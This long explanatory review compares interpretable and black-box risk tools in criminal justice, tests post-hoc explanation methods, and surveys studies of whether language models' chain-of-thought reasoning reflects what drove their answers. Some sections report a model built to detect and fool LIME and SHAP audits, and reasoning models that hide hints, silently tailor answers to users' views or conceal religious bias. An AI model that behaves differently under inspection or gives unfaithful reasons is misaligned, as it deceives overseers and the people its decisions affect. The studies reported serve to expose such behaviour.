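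Moving a model from one place to another reduced its accuracy more than making it interpretable did. For predictions of any reoffending within two years, the black boxes and long regressions that Wang and colleagues built in Kentucky lost between 0.035 and 0.060 of AUC when tested in Broward County, Florida. Models built in Broward County and tested in Kentucky lost between 0.046 and 0.120, perhaps partly because the Florida sample was so small. Interpretable models did no better than the others when moved. An agency that buys a national tool because it looks more sophisticated than a local points table could easily end up with worse predictions.

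Recorded reoffending partly reflects policing, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject error rates as a measure of what is lost by making a model fairer. Some of a black box's small accuracy advantage could also come from better predictions of where police make arrests. The Kentucky study reduces this problem by counting only charges that led to a conviction, while the Broward County study counts any new charge.

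Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed set of records underrate interpretable models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by using its models' results to find and correct errors in the data. However, a team could use an interpretable model to clean up its data and then train a black box on the result. Rudin's argument therefore supports building interpretable models during development, but a team would need a separate comparison to choose which model to use afterwards.

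### Benchmarks from other fields

Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a set of AUCs for data from outside criminal justice:

| Task | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Predicting heart disease | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Detecting card fraud | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matched or beat both black boxes on all three data sets. These figures come from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that supplies EBMs, whose developers had some interest in the outcome and chose which data sets to show. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the EBM, they got similar AUCs for income and fraud and a lower one for heart disease, 0.887, which was still above the published figure for XGBoost.

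### RisCanvi

Rudin co-wrote both Broward County comparisons with COMPAS that used CORELS and RiskSLIM, and so had a stake in the result. Singh and Castillo used SLIM, which Rudin also helped develop, but did their study in Catalonia, where prisons have used the risk tool RisCanvi since 2009. Staff consult it when they advise on parole and prison conditions. It is a logistic regression with 43 factors, including 20 that cannot change, such as age at first offence, and 23 that can, such as education.

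The researchers worked with justice department officials to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a program, which they applied to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. A person counted as reoffending only if a court imposed a new prison sentence within five years and the person went to prison. This is stricter than counting new arrests. The researchers built their models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent reoffended.

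Researchers compared RisCanvi with a SLIM points table and with CatBoost, a black box made of many decision trees. Outside auditors had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost. The researchers required both new models to treat progress in prison as lowering the predicted risk or leaving it unchanged.

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
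| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 15.0 points | 5.4 points | 5.9 points |

The gaps are between groups that differ by age, sex or nationality. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that the model classifies correctly. It matters here because 71 percent of people did not reoffend, so a tool that called everyone low risk would have an accuracy of 71 percent but a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent. RisCanvi is not far from calling everyone low risk.

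The comparison between SLIM and CatBoost bears most directly on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On new people, CatBoost's balanced accuracy was 0.7 points higher than SLIM's, but SLIM's points table had a much smaller gap in false positive rates. CatBoost's lead was larger on the records used to build the models, 78.1 to 75.8 percent, which suggests that some of the extra detail it learned was peculiar to those records. Singh and Castillo conclude that the case for replacing RisCanvi with a black box is weak when a readable model does as well. Rudin has proposed making this comparison with a readable model the legal test for some high-stakes uses.

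It is less clear whether SLIM is better than RisCanvi, since ordinary accuracy fell from 71.5 to 64.6 percent. Among the 1,881 people, SLIM would have correctly flagged roughly 370 more of those who reoffended and wrongly flagged roughly 500 more of those who did not. A prison service might welcome this change if it uses the score to offer extra support, but if it uses the score to refuse parole, it would keep hundreds more people in prison who would not have reoffended.

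### How often equally good models disagree

A large Rashomon set creates a problem as well as an opportunity, because two equally accurate models can misclassify different people. If each is wrong about 35 percent of people, with no overlap, their predictions differ for 70 percent. A prisoner's rating would then depend mostly on which model the agency happened to choose.

Singh and Castillo prove how bad this can get for a group of models. For K models that are wrong about an average share L of people, the chance that two of them agree about a random person is at least:

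1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [K(K − 1) ÷ 2]

Here μ is K × L, the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. The worst case occurs when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models with an average error of 35 percent, the formula gives a minimum of about 54 percent.

The researchers then collected 78 real points tables for Catalonia, all close to the best in accuracy and in the gaps between groups. Two tables picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91 percent of the time, far above the minimum. All 78 tables agreed on nearly 70 percent of people. The points for individual factors varied widely between tables, so the tables often reached the same prediction using different points.

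For the other 30 percent or so, more than 550 of the people released in 2019, at least one equally good table would have given a different answer. Most of them were close to the line between high and low risk. The figure may be higher elsewhere. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies found substantial disagreement on standard data sets, including the COMPAS records, and suggest that their own rules about fairness and progress in prison excluded some of the more unusual models.

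One proposal is to give each person the lowest score that any of the 78 tables produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the 2019 releases, this raised accuracy to 71.2 percent and kept balanced accuracy at 70.6 percent. Compared with a single SLIM table, the rule would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 80 more who reoffended. Part of the improvement arises because single tables tended to overestimate risk, since the training records for recent years included only people who had already reoffended, as five years had not yet passed for the rest.

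Equally accurate models can disagree, which limits what a defendant can learn from a readable one. A defendant might see from a scoring table that three earlier arrests led to a high rating, but another table, just as accurate, might have given those arrests less weight and rated the same person low. The defendant would also need the other tables, or the records to build them, to find this out. If the model is secret, the defendant cannot tell whether the score was a close call.

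### Studies that favour black boxes

Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025) start from the view that black boxes often outperform traditional methods, and ask whether this advantage is useful for predicting violence. Their review, *Machine learning for violence prediction*, covers 38 studies describing 40 models. Most of the studies reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The highest is far above the 0.784 that XGBoost reached for violent reoffending over two years in Kentucky.

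The high figures are hard to trust. The reviewers judged 31 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only three studies tested a model on data from another place or period. Many of the samples were too small. A complicated model needs many examples of the outcome for each factor it uses, or it will fit chance patterns in the data. The guidelines the reviewers followed recommend more than 20 examples per factor. Only six of the 40 models met that standard, and 20 had fewer than ten. Only eight studies reported whether the predicted risks matched how often violence occurred.

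The review covers only black boxes, so it can't show whether a simpler model would have done as well on the same records. It recommends black boxes only for highly complex data.

Kentucky remains the clearest case in which black boxes did better on criminal records, because the sample was large and the same researchers tested both kinds of model, but the black boxes' lead was small. The lead might be larger with richer records, for instance if an agency had detailed histories of each person's health, work and police contacts over time, and if interpretable models could not easily represent how those events combine.

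### Text and images

Rule lists and points tables need facts that a person can name. A single word in a page of notes means little by itself, as does any one of the millions of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point in a photograph. Neural networks turn these words and numbers into measurements that help with prediction but usually have no plain description.

In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) tried to predict the outcome of the next hearing in a criminal case. They used 2,533 cases from an American city, with details of the defendant and charges and court clerks' notes from each hearing. A language model called BERT converted the notes into numbers, and a second neural network used those numbers to choose among 20 outcomes, such as a guilty plea or a decision on bail. They gave the network the number of outcomes to pick each time, and about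 57 percent of its picks were right. Random picks, weighted by how common each outcome was, were right 18 percent of the time.

The researchers did not test an interpretable model, so the result does not show how much accuracy such a model would lose. Their method of labeling outcomes suggests that the loss could be modest. They wrote simple search patterns that picked out events such as "bond set" from the clerks' notes, and they found no mistakes in a sample of 100 entries. Those events are facts a person can name, and a rule list or an additive model could use them directly. Comparing that model with the neural network would show how much useful information remained in the rest of the text.

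Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in accuracy on images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build some forms of it into such networks without losing accuracy. One approach is case-based reasoning, in which the model classifies a new image by its resemblance to stored examples. A radiologist could look at the examples and judge whether the resemblance made medical sense, but would still not know how the network measured it. The model is therefore less transparent than a points table.

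Among the tools that courts and police use, risk assessments rely on the kind of data for which readable models lose little or no accuracy, and the only reason to keep such a tool closed is the owner's business interest. For facial recognition, nobody has shown that a model simple enough for a defendant to follow could match faces as well as a neural network. An agency that wants to use a neural network for this has to rely on other safeguards, such as independent evidence for each match, or on a second method that tries to explain what the network did.

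## Tests of methods that explain a black box after the fact

An agency that uses a model too complicated to read can add a post-hoc explanation of each output. A defendant might use the explanation to see which facts raised a score and check whether those facts are correct. But if the explanation misdescribes the model, the defendant could check the wrong facts.

The main methods are LIME, SHAP, partial dependence curves, counterfactual explanations and saliency maps. All except saliency maps can work just by feeding cases into the model and recording its outputs, so a company could permit them without revealing its formula if it let somebody run the queries.

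### LIME

A complicated model may behave simply among cases that closely resemble one another, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to design LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain one defendant's risk score, the program goes through four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the defendant's record by changing some of the facts at random.
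2. It runs the black box on every copy and notes the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real record.
4. It fits a short formula to the scores, so that the formula is most accurate for the copies with large weights.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. They might show that, for people like this defendant, each extra arrest adds about four points and each extra year of age takes off one. LIME looks for the formula with the lowest value of:

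Sum over all copies of [weight × (black box's score − formula's score)²] + penalty for length

Like CORELS and RiskSLIM, LIME trades accuracy against length. But CORELS and RiskSLIM measure accuracy by comparing predictions with whether people reoffended, while LIME measures only how well its formula agrees with the black box, so a good LIME explanation will reproduce the black box's mistakes.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They built classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words on average. This is encouraging, but the classifiers were simple enough to read, and nobody has the right answers for a model that is too complicated to read. The researchers accept that if a black box behaves erratically even among very similar cases, no short formula will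 describe it faithfully. Users also have to choose how quickly the weights shrink with distance, and a new set of random copies can change the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to predictions with a method called SHAP, which treats the facts about a person as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

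Suppose that a model puts a defendant's risk at 10 percent when it knows neither his age nor his prior offences, 30 percent when it knows only his age, 40 percent when it knows only his priors, and 80 percent when it knows both. The contribution of each fact depends on which one the model learns first:

| Order | Added by age | Added by priors |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then priors | 20 points (10 to 30) | 50 points (30 to 80) |
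| Priors, then age | 40 points (40 to 80) | 30 points (10 to 40) |
| Average | 30 points | 40 points |

SHAP credits age with 30 points and priors with 40. Together with the starting figure of 10 percent, they make up the full 80.

With more facts, SHAP averages over every possible order. The credit for one fact is the sum, over every set S of the other facts, of:

[s! × (M − s − 1)! ÷ M!] × [score knowing S and this fact − score knowing only S]

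Here M is the total number of facts and s is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before this one. With two facts it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that give each fact a numerical credit and add the credits up, only this formula has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the score, a missing fact gets no credit, and a fact's credit never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three.

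Exact calculation soon becomes slow, because 20 facts form more than a million sets, so programs usually estimate the credits from a sample. They also need a way to leave a fact out, since most models cannot run with a blank. They usually fill the blank with other people's values and average the scores. A common shortcut chooses those values without regard to the facts that remain, which can give an 18-year-old the criminal record of a 50-year-old. The credits then depend partly on how the model scores people who could not exist.

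### Partial dependence curves

LIME and SHAP explain one person's score, while a partial dependence curve shows how a model's average score across a whole population changes with one fact. To draw the curve for age, a program sets everyone's age to 20, leaves their other facts alone, runs the model on everyone and averages the scores. It then does the same for 21, 22 and so on.

Averaging can hide opposite effects. Suppose living with family lowers the score by 10 points for half of defendants and raises it by 10 points for the other half. The average curve would be flat, and a reader would wrongly conclude that living with family has no effect on the score.

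Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that when the facts are unrelated, adding up these curves summarizes a model as well as any set of one-fact curves can. The proof fails when the facts are correlated, as age and criminal history are. Setting everyone's age to 20 then creates the same kind of impossible people as SHAP's shortcut.

### Counterfactual explanations

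A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. They proposed the method partly because it helps people act on a decision or contest it without requiring the owner to reveal the model.

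The program searches for an altered case with the lowest value of:

λ × (score of the altered case − target score)² + distance from the real case

The method raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. It measures distance by dividing the change in each fact by that fact's median absolute deviation (the median of people's distances from the median value) and adding up the results. Explanations found with this measure tend to change only a few facts, which makes them easier to read.

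The nearest change may not reveal an error. In the earlier example of a man of 22 with two offences, one of which belongs to someone else, removing the wrong offence would reverse the CORELS list's prediction, and so would raising his age to 24. If the typical spread is 2 for offences and 8 years for age, removing an offence has a distance of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and adding two years has a distance of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The program would return the change in age, so he would learn that he would have been rated low risk at 24, which gives him no reason to check his record. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering people several different counterfactuals, which would make him more likely to see the useful one.

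Rudin raises a related problem with loans. The most helpful counterfactual is the one the applicant could most easily achieve, but the lender usually doesn't know whether that is paying off a debt or finding a better job.

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores. Some early results included an impossible value for race, partway between Black and white, so the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data. The network predicted below-average grades for one Black student with a college average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. The nearest case with an average prediction was a white student with a college average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

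The change of race shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. But the same network's counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that does not mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large statistical studies are a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

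### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a neural network's output. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effects. Calculating these effects usually requires access to the network's weights.

Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A map for a face match might likewise highlight the eyes and nose whether the match was right or wrong.

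Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change any map that describes the network's reasoning. They randomised the weights, throughout the network and one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on images with shuffled labels.

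*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights or the training data. Such a map may show little more than the edges in the picture, and it would look just as convincing if the network were broken.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result, finding that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the right label. Researchers still use the original test on new methods. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, the maps changed considerably after the researchers randomised the weights. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network, but the map may still leave out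 most of what the network does.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin's main objection to any method that explains one model with another is that an explanation worth adding must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be an equally good model that people could understand, and nobody would need the black box. When an explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, a defendant cannot tell whether his case is among the other 10 percent.

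A second model can match a risk tool's scores and still work differently, for example by using race when the tool does not. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions", because they describe patterns in the output without showing how the black box produced it.

The argument is strongest against a single simple model meant to represent the whole black box. LIME is designed only to match the black box around one case, and a user can measure how closely it does so. A counterfactual can be completely accurate, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered case. An exact SHAP value is also a correct answer to a precisely defined question. The danger is that people will infer more from counterfactuals and SHAP values than they support.

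Rudin also argues that if a tenth of explanations are wrong, people cannot trust any of them. This is reasonable for a judge who has to rely on an explanation without testing it, but an engineer who can test each one against the model may still find them useful for deciding what to investigate.

### A biased model with innocent explanations

LIME and SHAP both query the black box with altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner could exploit this. They used ProPublica's records for 6,172 defendants and built a model from three parts:

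- a racist rule that rated every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk
- a harmless rule that used an invented fact unrelated to race
- a detector that had learned to distinguish real records from altered ones

The model applied the racist rule to records that the detector classified as real and the harmless rule to the rest. Real defendants would therefore get ratings based on race. LIME and SHAP would mostly receive outputs from the harmless rule, and their explanations looked innocuous. The researchers got similar results with data on crime in American communities and on German loan applicants.

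The experiment shows that a seller could deceive an inspector in this way, but not that any seller has. The trick works only on an inspector who relies on explanations. An audit of real ratings, like ProPublica's, would have exposed this model because its false positive rate would be 100 percent for African American defendants and zero for everyone else. Anyone who could read the code would also have found the detector.

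*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that the problem is permanent, because a method that can only query a model and has no information about what causes what in the data can never certify that the model reasons fairly. They also cite research that found explanations to be less accurate for minorities, who may need them most.

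Popoola and Sheppard give an example of unequal treatment that an audit of outcomes would miss. Two loan applicants are identical except that they belong to different groups, and the model approves both. But it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. The approval rates still look fair. If the model were interpretable, anyone could see the unequal treatment in its formula.

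A LIME or SHAP explanation may still reveal a bias that nobody tried to hide, but it cannot certify that a model is fair. An agency that reports finding no sign of race in such explanations has not shown that its model ignores race.

### Methods that disagree

Explanations can also conflict without any intent to deceive. Selbæk and Hammer, citing a study by Krishna and colleagues, report that different methods routinely disagree about which facts drive a prediction.

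Explanations can disagree in this way even for a short rule list. The CORELS list, for example, predicts a new charge for a man of 40 with eight earlier offences because he has more than three. The prediction would be the same if he had seven or nine, so a LIME formula fitted to very similar records would give his offences no weight. SHAP compares him with defendants in general, many of whom have three offences or fewer, so it would attribute the prediction to his offences.

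Both explanations are correct. LIME describes what a small change would do, and SHAP describes what sets the defendant apart from other people. A judge and a defence lawyer who had the rule list could see why the two differ. If the model were a black box, they would have only the explanation the agency gave them, and the agency could choose the method that made the score look most reasonable.

### What SHAP cannot tell a defendant

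People often use a SHAP value to answer a practical question, such as whether a score would fall if a fact changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results, and proves that this inference is unreliable.

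The problem appears even in a model that uses only one fact. Suppose a model uses only age, and gives a man of 30 a risk of 40 percent when the average is 30 percent. SHAP's credits must add up to the difference from the average, so it credits his age with 10 percentage points, whether the model's scores are rising, falling or level around the age of 30. He therefore cannot tell from the 10 points whether he would score lower at 31.

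The theorem extends this to models with many facts. Choose any behaviour for the model near the defendant's case and any credit for one of his facts. Some model has both, because its designer can adjust the scores of people unlike the defendant until the average produces the chosen credit. One model in which the score rises with a fact can therefore give the same credit as another in which it falls. In the worst case, for someone who sees only the credits:

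Chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 100%

Tossing a coin also gives 50 + 50 = 100 percent.

This result covers every method that has two properties. The method's credits must add up to the difference between the score and the average, and when a model adds up a separate curve for each fact, each credit must depend only on that fact's curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which people often use on neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the model could take many different shapes, as a neural network can, so it does not apply to a plain weighted sum, which most methods explain correctly.

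Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks trained on eight standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the output responded much to that input. LIME and simpler local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

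*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that methods that credit each fact separately can fail even on very simple functions if some of the facts are correlated. It proposes a partial solution, crediting groups of related facts instead. For a risk score, such a group might include the number of arrests and the age at first arrest.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the fact and running the model again, much as Glenn Rodriguez did by hand with parole forms. This is also the best way to check whether a wrong entry matters. In the Shapley example, the defendant's priors received 40 points, but his risk would not necessarily fall by 40 points if they belonged to someone else. With no priors, the model might put his risk at 20 percent, which is 60 points lower. A defence lawyer who could enter corrected facts and see the new score would not need SHAP for this, and the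 company would not have to publish its formula.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

A test by Selbæk and Hammer produced the strongest recent evidence in favour of after-the-fact explanations. They reasoned that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses each fact, it should contain enough information to rebuild the model's predictions.

The researchers turned each explanation into a set of curves, one per fact. Partial dependence already produces curves. For SHAP and LIME, they averaged the credit each fact received across people with similar values of that fact. To predict a new case, they read each fact's effect from its curve and added the effects together. They fitted only the overall level, so the predictions could be no better than the explanation. As a check, they shuffled the values within each curve, which made the predictions worse than guessing the average.

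The researchers used four types of black box and 13 real data sets on subjects such as heart disease, spam and wine quality. None of the data came from criminal justice. The AUCs are for the data sets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Source of the predictions | Variation in the black box's output reproduced | AUC for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 100% | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | not reported | 0.900 |
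| SHAP | 80% | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence | 70% | 0.890 |
| LIME | 54% | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an agency can keep an accurate black box, add explanations and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They present this as evidence against Rudin's position, though they say it does not settle the debate.

The conclusion holds better for SHAP than for LIME. Out of every 1,000 pairs, predictions rebuilt from SHAP ranked about 22 fewer correctly than the black box did, while those rebuilt from LIME ranked 72 fewer. LIME did worse partly because its effects tended to be too small. When the researchers rescaled the curves, LIME reproduced 76 percent of the variation. They also left out one data set on which partial dependence had failed so badly with one type of black box that it dominated the averages. Leaving it out makes the results look somewhat better.

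The comparison with the additive model is less favourable to explanations. That model, which an agency could publish and use without any black box, had a slightly higher AUC than the predictions rebuilt from SHAP. The black box did better than both, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute its lead over the additive model to the way it combines facts. Separate curves cannot show those combinations, so the explanations left out the part of the black box that made it more accurate than an open model.

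An average can also hide large errors about individuals. SHAP missed a fifth of the variation in the black box's output. That error may be small for everyone or large for a few people whose scores depend on an unusual combination of facts, and a defendant would need to know whether he was one of those few.

#### Checking the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer also tested several scores used to rate explanations by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each score rated the original higher. Faithfulness correlation did so 98 percent of the time. But two measures that give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few facts rated the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. Another measure, infidelity, usually rated the original higher when the damage was random noise, but it rated explanations with shuffled curves higher 65 percent of the time. A court told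 that an explanation had scored well would need to ask which measure the expert had used.

Programming mistakes are another risk. In one mode, the standard LIME software stores its results under two labels, with opposite signs. Selbæk and Hammer found that choosing the more obvious label reversed every effect, so a fact that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. They caught the mistake during development and added an automatic check. The incident supports Rudin's warning that explaining a black box leaves people with two models to troubleshoot.

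### Which errors an explanation can expose

Explanations have worked well at exposing models that rely on plainly irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94 percent of the held-out test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

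On web pages from other sources, the program was right only 57 percent of the time. A version without many of the misleading words did worse on the original test, at 89 percent, but better on the new pages, at 69 percent. Someone who looked only at the original test would have chosen the program that did worse on the new pages.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After the students saw LIME explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 did. The students had all taken a course in machine learning, so other people may respond differently.

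The chest X-ray network that Zech and colleagues built had the same kind of flaw, as it picked up on the word "portable". Rudin opposes relying on explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions, but accepts that an explanation would have exposed this problem.

In all three cases, anyone who saw the explanation could recognise the problem, and an engineer could confirm it by removing the word or the snow and running the model again. Errors in risk scores are rarely so easy to spot. Earlier arrests are a plausible reason for a high score, so an explanation that highlights them will look sensible even if the arrests belong to someone else. An explanation that also gives the number of arrests will help, because a defendant with two will notice if the form lists eight. However, a printout of the inputs would expose the same error without an explanation method. It would also include every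 entry, while LIME usually shows only a few and could omit the incorrect one.

Some flaws cannot appear in an explanation. LIME explains images by greying out patches, so it cannot show that a model labels every brown-tinted photograph as old-fashioned, because the tint covers the whole image. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had such a flaw, because it predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. SHAP could have divided each patient's score correctly among earlier treatments and bills, and every explanation would have looked reasonable.

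## Tests of the reasons that language models give

LIME and SHAP use a separate program to explain a black box, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can generate an explanation itself. An official could give one a prisoner's file, ask whether to grant parole, and receive the answer "refuse" with three fluent paragraphs of reasons.

The model behind those paragraphs is still a black box. It is a neural network, usually with billions of weights, that calculates a probability for every word that could come next, adds one of the likelier words to the text and repeats the calculation. It generates reasons the same way as any other text, and nothing in the process forces them to match the calculation that made "refuse" likely. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this kind of match, called faithfulness, from plausibility,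 which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may give users unjustified confidence in the result.

Reasons that a model gives after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. But developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. This writing, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its answer, so it can affect the result. It may still leave out other things that affected the result.

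### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for such omissions without seeing the weights:

1. They ask the model a question and record the answer.
2. They ask again with one change, such as a note that a professor favours answer C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switches to C.
4. They count how many of those cases have reasoning that mentions the note.

Disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

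Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they put worked multiple-choice examples in the prompt and reordered the options so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. Across the experiments, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The two models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now obsolete, and neither was a reasoning model.

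Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint led the models to switch answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

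Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The questions came from exams in science, law and other subjects, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate depended heavily on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Disclosure rate |
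|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ran from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models did not do clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. As possible reasons, Young suggests more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a more generous count of acknowledgments. A second counting method, applied to the same answers, raised the disclosure rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. A single figure is therefore a poor measure of how honest a model's reasoning is, although every study has found some omissions.

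People affected by a decision may see even less, because they usually receive the answer without the reasoning before it. Young used a simple keyword search and found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the search found them in 93 percent of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers. An agency that keeps only the final answer may be discarding the best available record of what influenced that answer.

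### Preferences that the model finds for itself

An official's AI assistant would often find information by searching emails and case files, rather than reading it in the official's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this situation on 15 models, including some of the largest open models of 2026. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the material reveals the user's political views. The researchers checked whether the model's answer leaned towards those views and whether its reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them.

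Silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the model's answers follow the preference and its reasoning mentions this in 60 percent of those cases, the model has tailored 20 percent of all its answers without disclosing it.

All 15 models recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when the preference came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when the same words appeared in the user's message. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from a tool. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tool and message for seven models and widened it for four. Warning them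 that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably help.

The researchers then gave the transcripts to another language model and asked it to detect tailoring. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Showing it the reasoning as well as the question and answer raised the AUC by at most 0.019 when the preference was in the message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. The test concerned users' opinions, not facts about a defendant. But it would be a serious fault if a model quietly tailored a briefing to the views of the judge who requested it, and reading the chain of thought might not reveal this.

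### Loans, job interviews and missing facts

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a similar test on seven models that assessed applications for loans, job interviews and university places. A program wrote two versions of each application that differed in one fact, such as the applicant's religion, and counted the pairs in which the decision changed. Chance should produce about equally many changes in each direction, so a clear surplus in one direction shows that the fact had an effect. The researchers called the effect unverbalized if the reasoning cited the fact in no more than 30 percent of the pairs in which the decision changed.

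Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In its reasoning about one pair of applicants with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one but decided that good credit outweighed it for the other. It did not cite religion in either case. A rejected applicant who read only his own explanation would see a sensible concern about debt and have no reason to suspect another cause.

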